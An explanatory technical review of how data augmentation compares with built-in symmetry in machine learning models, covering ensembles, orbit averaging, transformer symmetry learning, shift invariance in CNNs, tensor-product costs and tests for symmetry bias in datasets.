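| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 |
| Average of the four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

All four models have zero loss on the augmented data, but none of them is invariant. Turning the starting weights turns the final weights in the same way, so if all four starts are equally likely, the average of the four models is invariant throughout training.

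The theorem requires a symmetric distribution of starting parameters, such as the usual independent normal distributions with equal variance. The architecture must also allow the transformed version of every network it can express. A convolutional network with square filters meets this condition for quarter-turns, but one with lopsided filters doesn't, because a turned filter no longer fits the permitted shape.

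An ensemble could be invariant and still differ from a network with the symmetry built in. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, in the limit of infinite width, the average of ordinary networks trained on augmented data converges to the average of corresponding group convolutional networks, which have the symmetry built in. The result holds for squared losses and small learning rates. Among results for neural networks, it is the closest to the ridge equivalence, but it concerns averages over infinitely many training runs. Averaging even ten networks takes ten training runs, and each prediction takes ten passes.

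### A single network can fit every copy and still not be invariant

Each row of the table above is a model that fits all its augmented data perfectly. The model with weights (1.5, 1, 0.5, 1) gives the right answer for both diagonal images, but its outputs for the four images with one black pixel are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. Augmentation has made its outputs equal on the training orbit, but this doesn't determine its outputs elsewhere. Lyle and colleagues observed this failure in neural networks, where the learned invariance broke down outside the training distribution.

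Gradient descent on augmented data preserves an invariance the model already has, if the architecture meets the condition above. In the image model, if all four weights start equal and every step uses all four copies, the gradients are equal, so the weights stay equal. A step on one randomly turned copy can make the weights unequal. Networks also start from random weights, which are almost never symmetric, and training is not guaranteed to make them symmetric. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* reports that theorists had proved augmentation and restricted architectures equivalent for linear models, but had only local guarantees for single nonlinear networks.

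Adding a penalty can help, as it does in ridge regression. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) shows that combining augmentation with regularisation can make the trained model equivariant.

Measurements inside networks suggest that ordinary augmentation achieves much less. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared the spatial patterns in each layer before and after small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, using an invariance score that is 1 when the patterns stay aligned. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the score from about 0.28 to 0.41. The final prediction can be more stable, because later steps may discard the differences.

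One remedy is to average the trained network's outputs at test time over the input's orbit, the set of all its transformed versions. When the data are symmetric, this averaging never increases the expected squared error, and Lyle and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss. It also made Adly's augmented model match the invariant one.

Convexity is essential because averaging a classifier's scores over copies of an input can increase a loss that isn't convex, such as the proportion of wrong answers. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is positive, the correct answer is "yes", and the scores on four copies are 1, 1, 1 and −4. The classifier gets three copies right, but the average score is −0.25, so averaging makes it wrong on all four.

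Lyle and colleagues also compare PAC-Bayes upper bounds on the error rate, which apply to predictors drawn at random from a trained distribution. Part of the bound measures how far training has moved this distribution from its starting point. Orbit averaging never increases this distance and can reduce it, because different networks may become the same function after averaging. Averaging over a random sample of transformations also reduces the distance, but by less. Augmentation leaves it unchanged. These bounds support their ranking of averaging first, augmentation second, and using neither last.

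### Which symmetries a small transformer learns from a few copies

The theorems on ensembles assume full augmentation or fresh random transformations at every step. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when each example has only a limited number of transformed copies. They used a small transformer, a network in which every element of the input takes a weighted average of information from all the others. The inputs were sets of points in space. One data set had five artificial classes that differ in properties unchanged by stretching or rotation, such as the number of holes, and the other, ModelNet10, contains ten kinds of object.

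The model quickly learned to ignore transformations that preserve angles, such as rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale. It needed many more copies for transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, and even then its accuracy was lower and its predictions changed more between copies. On ModelNet10, shifts and changes of scale took the fewest copies, rotations took more, and combinations of rotations and shifts were harder still.

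They also trained models on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The transformer's invariance extended beyond the training range, most easily for scale and least easily for shifts. DeepSets did much worse, and its accuracy fell almost to chance for larger shifts. PointNet, which has extra modules that can learn to align the points, was the most accurate overall. The number of copies needed therefore depends on the architecture as well as the group.

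The way transformers compute attention, the weights in their averages, helps to explain why rotations are easy. In the simplest case, the score between two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ is proportional to

$$x_i^{\top} B\, x_j$$

where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product, which rotation doesn't change. With 2 and 2 on the diagonal of $B$, the point (1, 0) has a score of 2 with itself, both before and after a quarter-turn. With 2 and 1 on the diagonal, the score falls from 2 to 1.

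Training doesn't have to make $B$ a multiple of the identity. The network converts each point's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and these depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same weights as 5 and 3, about 0.88 and 0.12. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that the attention weights stay the same under a rotation $R$ exactly when

$$x_i^{\top}\big(RBR^{\top}-B\big)(x_j-x_k)=0$$

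for all points $i$, $j$ and $k$ in the input. This condition involves only the points actually present, so a model can meet it on its data without meeting it everywhere. After training with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention weights on new objects barely changed when the objects turned.

The trained model handles shifts differently. Attention concentrates on one point of the object, and the attention step's output tends to be in the opposite direction to the input. This is consistent with subtracting a landmark's position from every point, which leaves only relative positions. Normalisation inside the network removes most of the effect of changes in scale.

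The same group also trained transformers to predict the direction perpendicular to an object's surface, which should turn with the object. The models became approximately equivariant, but their learned weights did not satisfy the condition for exact equivariance on all inputs. The symmetry seems to hold only near the data. These experiments used small models and point sets and didn't test the proposed mechanisms by altering them inside the trained network.

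### How the error depends on the number of transformations

The three-part bound by Bouyahia and colleagues includes the effect of using a limited number of transformations. Let $S$ be the set of $n$ training examples, $E$ the $k$ random transformations applied to them, and $W$ the trained parameters. The expected gap between the error on new data and the augmented training loss is at most

$$R\left(\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,\bar P)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_i(E;W)}{k}}\right)$$

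$R$ limits how widely the loss can vary and equals 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. $D$ measures how much the original data distribution $P$ differs from the augmented distribution $\bar P$. $I(S;W)$ is the information that the trained parameters contain about the training examples, and $I_i(E;W)$ is the information they contain about the choice of transformations, given example $i$. If $I_i(E;W)$ stays the same, using four times as many transformations halves the final term.

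For an invariant model, the final term is zero for any $k$, because the choice of transformations has no effect on training. But the first term can be much larger than the true contribution to the error. Suppose all the images in a data set are upright, none is a turned version of another, and augmentation adds all four quarter-turns. Each original image then has a quarter of its previous probability, so $D=\ln 4$, and the first term adds 0.83 to the bound for a loss between 0 and 1. The true contribution is zero, because an invariant model has the same error on upright and turned images.

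Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three terms to the greatest distance augmentation can move an input. Larger movements can make the model depend less on individual examples, but they increase the difference between the original and augmented data. This trade-off fits the common experience that mild augmentation helps and extreme augmentation hurts. The result is an upper bound, so it can't determine the best augmentation strength for a particular model.

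### Training on a 50-degree wedge

Adding parameters doesn't make up for training data that leave out a whole range of orientations. Wang (2026) tested this in *Certified World Models* with models that predict how a system's state changes over time. The system was artificial, and rotating its state rotated every later state in the same way. The training data covered a 50-degree wedge, and the tests covered the full circle.

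The equivariant model's error outside the wedge was only 1.1 to 1.2 times its error inside. Wang compared it with unconstrained networks of 3,800 to 337,000 parameters. Increasing their size cut their error inside the wedge by a factor of 31 to 166. The largest network, with 56 times as many parameters as the equivariant model, had a lower error than that model inside the wedge, but its error outside was still 10 to 155 times higher.

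Wang also gives a worst-case argument for why size doesn't help. Suppose all we know about the correct function, apart from its values on the training data, is that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. Then two functions that fit all the training data can still differ by $2Lr$ at a distance $r$ from the nearest training input. Any prediction there is off by at least $Lr$ for one of them, however large the model. If we also know the symmetry, we can rule out most of these functions. A particular task may be easier than this worst case.

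Training on rotated copies adds the missing orientations. Wang tested this on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The original training data covered orientations within 50 degrees of a reference direction. After ten predicted steps, an unconstrained network trained without augmentation had 1.84 to 2.75 times as much error outside that range as inside it. Adding rotations over the full circle closed the gap, bringing the ratio to between 0.93 and 1.02. Even without augmentation, the gap on PushT was much smaller than in the artificial system.

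Another test used states of six numbers and actions that could reverse any of their signs, giving 64 combinations. After training on seven of them (no reversal and the six single reversals), a model with built-in symmetry predicted all 64 to machine precision. An unconstrained network trained on the same seven had an error of 0.59 when all six signs changed. Training it on about half of the combinations reduced the error to roughly 0.0001. That is small enough for many purposes, but it required several times as many combinations, and only testing the remaining ones could confirm that it worked.

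Small deviations can matter when a model repeatedly uses its own predictions as inputs. If the system doubles any error at each step, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps. Wang proves that an approximately equivariant model can fail in this way, while an exactly equivariant one has the same error in every orientation. On PushT, where small errors grow slowly, the augmented model matched the exactly equivariant one after ten steps.

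In the companion paper *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026), augmentation over the whole group brought the ratio of error in unseen orientations to error in seen ones down to between 1.06 and 1.46, compared with 1.00 for the equivariant models. Their error can still be large, though. On one three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's relative error was about 0.43 in every orientation, where predicting no change scores 1.

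### Teaching the symmetry with an extra loss

Augmentation gives a network the correct answer for each copy but no information about how the copies are related. An extra loss term can supply that information, much like the invariance hints of the early 1990s. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) uses such a term to train TransIP, a transformer that predicts the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

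The transformer first turns a molecule $m$ into an embedding $f(m)$, a list of numbers from which it calculates the energy. A small additional network, $T$, receives this embedding and a rotation $g$, and has to predict the embedding of the rotated molecule. The extra loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\big\|f(gm)-T\big(g,f(m)\big)\big\|^2$$

Requiring $f(gm)=f(m)$ instead would make the embedding invariant and remove information about direction, which the network may need to predict forces. With $T$, the embedding can change when the molecule turns, as long as the change is predictable. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the errors in energy and force. This loss alone wouldn't be enough, since an embedding that is the same for every molecule would make it zero, and a predictable change in the embedding could still change the energy.

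Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with the same transformer trained on rotated copies. Both had 14 million parameters and trained for five passes through the data. With one million molecules, TransIP's extra loss reduced the force error from 600 to 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) and the energy error from 120 to 58 meV per atom. With four million, TransIP's force error was 147 against the other model's 180, but the energy errors were almost equal, at 22.3 and 23.5. More data made up for most of the difference in energy but less of the difference in force.

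They then trained TransIP for 80 passes and compared it with eSEN and GemNet-OC, two kinds of network with the symmetry built in:

| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, 14 million parameters | 3.99 | 31.90 |
| TransIP, 85 million parameters | 2.22 | 20.42 |
| TransIP, 302 million parameters | 1.60 | 14.70 |
| eSEN, small, forces calculated from the energy | 1.89 | 11.10 |
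| eSEN, medium, forces predicted directly | 1.32 | 6.78 |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 8.98 |

The largest TransIP model predicted energies more accurately than the small eSEN model, but every equivariant model in the comparison had a lower overall force error than TransIP. TransIP was faster, though. On one graphics processor, its largest version processed about 25,000 atoms per second and its smallest about 160,000, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN model.

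## Which transformations cannot be built in, and what does building them in cost?

Augmentation works with any transformation that a program can apply to an example. Methods that build invariance into a model require the transformations to form a group, so each one must be reversible, and they also require a formula for the transformations. Many useful transformations don't meet these conditions. Even for those that do, real networks often fall short of exact invariance, and the exact methods can take a lot of computation.

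### Transformations that lose information

Covering part of an image destroys the pixels underneath. Suppose covering a pixel turns it white, and a model of four-pixel black-and-white images must keep the same output when any pixel is covered. Covering the pixels of any image one at a time eventually produces the all-white image, so an exactly invariant model must give all sixteen images the same output. Rotations don't have this effect because they are reversible, so they never turn images from different orbits into the same image.

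Crops and blur cause the same problem if a model must ignore any amount of them, because repeated cropping leaves a single pixel and repeated blurring leaves an even grey. Augmentation avoids the problem by limiting the change to each image. A program can cover a tenth of a photograph and keep its label without implying anything about a completely covered one.

A change of viewpoint is reversible in the world, but a photograph of the front of a mug doesn't show the back, so no formula can compute one view from the other. Nobody has a formula that produces every paraphrase of a sentence either, and a long chain of small rewordings can change the meaning. But augmentation needs only examples of these changes, which we can get by photographing a mug from both sides or asking someone to rewrite a sentence.

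*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) uses this freedom to choose transformations automatically. Its method aims to pick each transformation with a probability proportional to the loss it causes. If three transformed copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it should pick them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time. The method only has to apply a transformation and measure the loss, so the transformation doesn't need a derivative. The method also adjusts the share of transformed copies during training, using more of them while their loss is above a chosen limit.

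### Rescaling objects one at a time

When one person in a scene walks towards the camera, that person gets larger while everyone else stays the same size. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of local rescaling in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*. These rescalings do not form a group, because a growing object can cover its neighbour, and shrinking it again doesn't bring back the hidden pixels.

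They therefore approximated it with a group that stretches some parts of the image and squeezes others without hiding any part. In one dimension, a continuous increasing function $l$ moves each point $x$ between 0 and 1 to $l(x)$ and leaves both ends in place. For example, $l$ could stretch the left half to fill the range from 0 to 0.8 and squeeze the right half into the rest. The inverse function undoes this, and applying two such functions in a row gives another function of the same kind.

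Rahman and colleagues compared several ways of making image networks respect these changes. Augmentation trains on randomly rescaled images. Input canonicalisation uses a small network to choose one of 64 rescalings, then undoes it before the main network sees the image. Their own method does the same to the features between the network's layers, and predicts the rescaling instead of searching a list. The table gives averages over the networks they tested:

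| Task | Augmentation | Input canonicalisation | Feature canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects (overlap score, 3 networks) | 81.8 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Reading three-digit numbers (accuracy, 6 networks) | 93.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs (accuracy, 4 networks) | 78.0 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, input canonicalisation did worse than augmentation with every network, by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to distortion of the image. On the handwritten numbers, canonicalisation did better with all six networks, although a breakdown by digit size for one of them shows augmentation ahead in every size range.

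In the outlining task, the networks with canonicalisation started from the augmented network's weights, so their scores measure what canonicalisation adds to augmentation. On ImageNet, no method made predictions much steadier. Even feature canonicalisation reduced their variation between rescaled copies by only about 1 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why convolutional networks are not exactly shift-invariant

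Shifts do form a group, but convolutional networks are not exactly invariant to them because of skipped positions, image borders and nonlinear layers.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates the effect of skipping with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A pooling layer that takes the larger value from each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If we move the row one place to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, the same layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average output rises from 0.5 to 1.

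Taking the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, would be equivariant and gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping only every second value breaks the equivariance. According to the sampling theorem, dropping values this way is safe only if they change slowly compared with the distance between the samples. Faster changes appear as slow ones that were not in the original values, which is called aliasing.

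Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that convolutional architectures violate the sampling theorem, and that small shifts or changes of scale can drastically alter their predictions. Augmentation didn't solve the problem, because it made the networks invariant to these changes only for images very similar to typical training images.

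The anti-aliasing remedy blurs the values before skipping any. Replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour turns the sequence of maxima into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeating. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The average is now the same for both, but the individual values still differ by 0.25, and later nonlinear layers can turn that difference into a different prediction.

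*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) removes the remaining difference by having the layer compare the possible selections of positions and keep the one with the largest values overall, instead of always starting from the first position. In the example, both rows then give 1, 1, 1, 1. This is a form of canonicalisation, and it makes the invariance exact for shifts that wrap around.

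Image borders make translation invariance harder to build in. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network with one convolutional layer and a single five-by-five filter learned to identify a patch's location perfectly, which a shift-invariant network could not do. The network can learn a filter that responds at some distance from the patch, so for one location the response falls outside the image and is lost. In deep networks, each feature can depend on an area larger than the whole image, so borders affect features far from them.

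When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. No reversible transformation of the image describes this change of crop. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested how such shifts affect networks by cutting a 224 by 224 pixel square from a slightly larger image and moving the square by one pixel. They checked whether any such move changed the predicted class. They also used each network's features to find the most similar of 1,300 images in the same class, and checked whether any move changed the match.

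| Network | Accuracy | Class stays the same | Closest match stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| DINOv2, a large transformer | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC, exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 98.7% | 94.7% |

Moving the square by one pixel could change the closest match for 38 percent of images with DINOv2, and for 10 percent even with AFC. Shifman and Weiss propose crop selection, which scores every smaller square within the image by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. The images before and after the move usually contain the same highest-scoring square, so the network receives identical pixels. The method fails when the move pushes that square out of the image or brings in one with a higher score, and it lowers DINOv2's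 accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Vision transformers have a version of the skipping problem because they cut the image into a grid of separate patches. Training can partly make up for this. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured hundreds of trained networks and found that larger, more accurate ones tend to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. It also found that transformers can be more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. Much of the remaining error came from aliasing in ordinary layers, including nonlinearities, which can create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent.

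The problem is still not fully solved. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) introduced a transformer whose attention is equivariant to whole-pixel and fractional-pixel shifts. It was more robust than models of similar size to shifts chosen to cause errors, and its accuracy was competitive. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages predictions over $K$ positions of the patch grid, which takes $K$ passes through the network. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) proposes another replacement for pooling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) averages a convolutional network's final features over all positions, but accuracy still peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling step.

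### Large groups without averaging

Orbit averaging over all 3,628,800 orders of ten items takes about an hour per prediction at one millisecond per pass. With twenty items, it would take 77 million years. Other constructions for the same group, such as the sum in DeepSets, can require far less computation.

For kernel regression, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, enforce invariance to a finite group by imposing it only for the group's generators, a set of transformations that combine to produce all the others. For example, every reordering of ten items can be made by repeatedly swapping the first two items and moving every item one place along, with the last item moving to the front. A function that stays the same under these two changes therefore stays the same under all 3,628,800 reorderings, so two conditions are enough.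 Any finite group $G$ has a set of at most $\log_2 |G|$ generators.

Averaging over the generators alone would not give an invariant function, just as averaging over turns by 0 and 90 degrees did not. Soleymani and colleagues instead write the function as a sum of fixed waves. A transformation then only mixes their coefficients, so invariance becomes a set of linear equations. Their algorithm first estimates the coefficients from the data as if there were no symmetry, then finds the nearest coefficients that satisfy the equations for the generators.

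On a circle, for example, repeating a quarter-turn produces all four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. A quarter-turn rotates the two coefficients of the waves with frequency $k$, as a pair, by $90k$ degrees. At frequency 1, this changes every pair except two zeros, so the algorithm deletes those waves. At frequency 4, the pair makes a full turn and is unchanged, so the algorithm keeps those waves. The result is exactly invariant to all four rotations, although the algorithm imposed invariance only to the quarter-turn.

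The running time grows with a power of $\log|G|$, whereas for averaging it grows with $|G|$. An infinite group may have no finite set of generators, so *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* draws transformations at random and keeps each one that rules out functions the earlier ones allowed. With $r$ coefficients, at most $r$ transformations can be kept, and a limited number of draws finds enough of them with high probability.

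The faster algorithms may lose some of the statistical benefit. If the number of waves is fixed in advance, the random method achieves the best possible error rate for invariant functions. For smooth functions in general, both algorithms are guaranteed only the rate of a method that doesn't use the symmetry. It is an open question whether any fast algorithm can achieve the full saving that Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved for invariant kernels. These results don't cover neural networks.

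### Why tensor products are expensive

For continuous rotations, the main cost is usually the tensor product, which combines two geometric features into new ones. Suppose both inputs have one feature of each degree from 0 to $L$, and we want outputs up to the same degree. Every permitted combination of two input degrees and an output degree is a path. The number of paths grows as $L^3$. In the simplest program, each path needs a sum over all components of the three features ($2l+1$ for degree $l$), which is another factor of $L^3$. The total therefore grows as $L^6$:

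| Highest degree $L$ | Numbers in each input | Paths | Terms to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 615 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 3,436 |
| 6 | 49 | 175 | 98,245 |

Degree 6 takes about 29 times as much work as degree 3, and for large $L$, doubling the degree multiplies the work by 64. A network repeats this computation for every pair of neighbouring atoms and every channel (parallel copy of the features). *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that including reflections can multiply the work by another four, because the network has to carry two versions of each feature that behave differently in a mirror. Designers therefore usually stop at a low degree, which can limit what the model is able to represent.

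Most of the terms are zero, and skipping them reduces the growth in computation to $L^5$. If one input only describes the direction to a neighbouring atom, the network can first rotate everything so that this direction lies along an axis. Nearly all of that input's components are then zero, and the computation grows as $L^3$.

The Gaunt tensor product, from *Enabling Efficient Equivariant Operations in the Fourier Basis via Gaunt Tensor Products* (2024), also takes time that grows as $L^3$, but it works for any inputs. It treats each input as a function on a sphere, multiplies the two functions point by point, and converts the product back into features. *The Price of Freedom* (Xie, Daigavane and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method is faster because it computes less, merging all paths that lead to the same output degree. It also can't produce a cross product, because multiplying two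 functions gives the same result in either order, while swapping the vectors in a cross product reverses its sign.

They tested this by training networks to recognise eight block shapes like three-dimensional Tetris pieces, two of which were mirror images of each other. Every network with the full tensor product reached 100 percent accuracy, but none with the Gaunt product did, because that product couldn't distinguish the mirror images.

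Xie, Daigavane and colleagues solved this in *Asymptotically Fast Clebsch-Gordan Tensor Products with Vector Spherical Harmonics* (2026) by using functions that assign a vector to each point of the sphere. Their algorithm computes the full tensor product, and its running time grows as $L^4 \log^2 L$. This is close to the minimum, because the full result contains on the order of $L^4$ numbers.

A method with a better growth rate can still run more slowly. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, while tensor products consist of many small, irregular sums. In the 2025 benchmarks by Xie and colleagues, the full product with zeros skipped needed the fewest arithmetic operations but took the longest. The Gaunt product was faster because it kept the processor busier. When Xie and colleagues adjusted for how much each method can express, the full product was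 fastest.

Memory access causes further delays. Programs often process each pair of atoms separately, so many parts of the processor add results to the same atom at once and have to wait for one another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LunaTP* that this step can take more than 30 percent of the running time. Their program collects all contributions to an atom in fast memory on the chip and writes the total once. It trained models up to 28.7 times faster than e3nn, a widely used library, and up to 3.1 times faster than a more recent competitor. Much of the running time of older programs therefore came from the implementation, although the time needed to compute the full product still rises steeply with $L$.

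### Constraints can make training harder

Equivariant networks can also be hard to train even when the symmetry is correct. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) describes a common conjecture that this happens because the constraints block some of the routes training could take and can trap it at poor parameter settings. A constrained network can't get around a region of high loss by passing through settings that are not symmetric, as an unconstrained network might.

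The evidence for this is still incomplete. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) found that the loss around the final parameters was closer to a simple bowl shape for unconstrained models than for equivariant ones, but it didn't examine the paths training took to those parameters. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) notes that good training practices are less established for equivariant networks, so some of the difficulty may come from unsuitable training settings.

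*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (Pertigkiozoglou and Chatzipantazis, 2024) proposes relaxing the equivariance constraint during training and restoring it by the end. The method adds an unconstrained term to the network's inner layers and gradually reduces it to zero. The finished network is exactly equivariant, and in experiments with several architectures it generalised better than networks constrained throughout training. However, the model is not equivariant while the extra term is present, so the proof that augmented copies add nothing does not apply during that period.

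The extra term adds computation to training, and designers must choose which layers to relax. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* learns how much to relax each layer. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) instead adds a single signal to the input and fades it out during training, which takes almost no extra computation. This method matches or outperforms strictly equivariant training, so relaxation does not always help.

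### Symmetric functions can still be hard to learn

Gradient descent cannot learn some invariant functions, however well the constraint is handled. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that never see individual examples. They receive only averages of functions they choose of the input and label, each with an error of up to a small tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples.

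For yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits that are invariant to a group $G$, they proved that learning every function in the class takes at least

$$\frac{2^{\,n-1}\,\tau^2}{|G|}$$

questions. The symmetry can divide the bound by the size of the group, but this helps little if the group is small compared with $2^n$. With cyclic shifts and a fixed tolerance, the number of questions grows roughly as $2^n/n$, which is close to the number of orbits. For 100 bits, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$. If any reordering of the bits is allowed, the answer depends only on how many ones there are, and the number of questions grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

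Kiani and colleagues proved similar results for neural networks. The number of questions needed to learn functions that a graph network can compute with a single round of message passing can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. These are worst cases, and the functions that matter in practice may be much easier to learn. The larger class without the symmetry constraint is at least as hard to learn, so the results don't mean that symmetry makes learning harder. In some cases the difficulty lies with gradient descent. It cannot efficiently learn invariant polynomials with few terms, but a different algorithm from Kiani and colleagues can.

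## What happens when the symmetry is inexact or the data have a preferred orientation?

One example per orbit is enough for an invariant model, even if some members of the orbit are more common than others, as long as they all have the same label. But the model can't use a preferred orientation as a clue to the label, as an unconstrained model could.

### Three departures from perfect symmetry

A symmetry is false if the transformation changes the label, as when a half-turn reverses the arrow on a road sign. An invariant model then makes errors that no amount of data can correct.

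A symmetry can also hold exactly even when the data have a preferred orientation, as in the photographs of upright mugs. Invariance then doesn't force the model to make errors, but the model may lose useful information.

The third possibility is a symmetry that holds only for small transformations or only approximately. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a tilt of 20 degrees, but nine such tilts add up to a half-turn, which makes it a 9. A model that is exactly invariant to the 20-degree tilt is also invariant to the half-turn, so exact invariance can't be limited to small rotations. In other tasks, every transformation changes the answer slightly. For example, a robot's left and right arms may be mirror images in the design, but one motor may be a little weaker than the other.

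*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced related terms, which *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) applies to each pair of an input and a transformation. Equivariance is *correct* for a pair if the transformed input can occur in the data and has the label that the symmetry predicts, *incorrect* if it can occur but has a different label, and *extrinsic* if it can't occur. A model can have all three in different parts of its data. According to the 2022 paper, incorrect equivariance always harms learning, as it did for Adly's wrong-group model, but extrinsic equivariance may help.

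### What an invariant model loses on 6 and 9

Suppose every 9 in a data set is exactly a 6 turned upside down. Each 9 then shares an orbit with a 6, and a model that is invariant to half-turns has to give both the same answer. If all ten digits are equally common, the model gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90 percent. An unconstrained model can tell them apart by checking whether the loop is at the bottom or the top. In general, an invariant classifier is most accurate when it chooses the most common label in each orbit.

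Real handwriting is less extreme, because people don't draw a 9 as a perfect upside-down 6. Lawrence and colleagues measured the effect of invariance on accuracy using MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A small convolutional network reached 98.8 percent accuracy without augmentation. Averaging its outputs over the four quarter-turns, in both training and testing, gave 98.0 percent, and training on rotated copies gave 97.6 percent. Invariance therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But when they tested the unaugmented network on randomly rotated digits, its accuracy fell to 40.7 percent.

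### Detecting a preferred orientation

Lawrence and colleagues measure symmetry bias without needing to know how the data were collected. They split the data set in half, apply a random transformation to every input in one half, and train a small network to tell the two halves apart. The network's accuracy on new inputs is the measure of bias. If all orientations are equally common, the random transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, and no classifier can do better than 50 percent.

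For a single orbit with $r$ members, which occur in the data with probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$, the best possible score is

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\min\!\Big(\frac{1}{r},\, \theta_i\Big)$$

If the scanner puts the small image's one black pixel at the top left 70 percent of the time and in each other corner 10 percent of the time, the best score is $1 - \tfrac12(0.25 + 0.3)$, or 72.5 percent. If the pixel is always at the top left, the best score is 87.5 percent rather than 100, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0 degrees and leave the image unchanged.

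MNIST scored 86.9 percent for quarter-turns, almost the maximum. The score for rotations in space, where the maximum is 100 percent, was 93.9 percent for ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories, and 98.3 percent for QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules. The objects in the usual version of ModelNet40 have been deliberately aligned. The commercial program that generated the shapes of the QM9 molecules has an option to align them, though nobody chose an orientation to help with prediction. The QM9 score barely depended on the size of the classifier, with 98.0 percent for a network of 27,000 parameters and 98.4 percent for one of 3.2 million.

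The test also works for other symmetries, such as reordering. Some language models learn to generate crystals from text that lists the atoms one by one. The order has no physical meaning, yet a classifier could tell original lists from shuffled ones 95 percent of the time. This could explain an earlier finding that shuffling the atoms during training made the generated crystals worse.

A score near 50 percent doesn't prove that the data are symmetric, because the classifier may have missed the pattern. Lawrence and colleagues give an example with two interleaved spirals, one at height 0 and the other at height 1, where the task is to say which spiral a point is on. The transformation switches the height. Augmentation does harm here, because a point's height alone reveals its label. But the classifier scored about 50 percent. To notice that a point is at the wrong height, it would first have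 to work out from the other two coordinates which spiral the point belongs to, and that is difficult.

### Does the orientation reveal the label?

A preferred orientation matters most when it helps predict the label. The second measure from Lawrence and colleagues tests for this. A small equivariant network with random, untrained weights assigns each input an orientation, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. They then repeat the process with randomly rotated inputs, where the orientation carries no information, and take the ratio of the two errors (or accuracies). A ratio of 1 means the orientation doesn't help.

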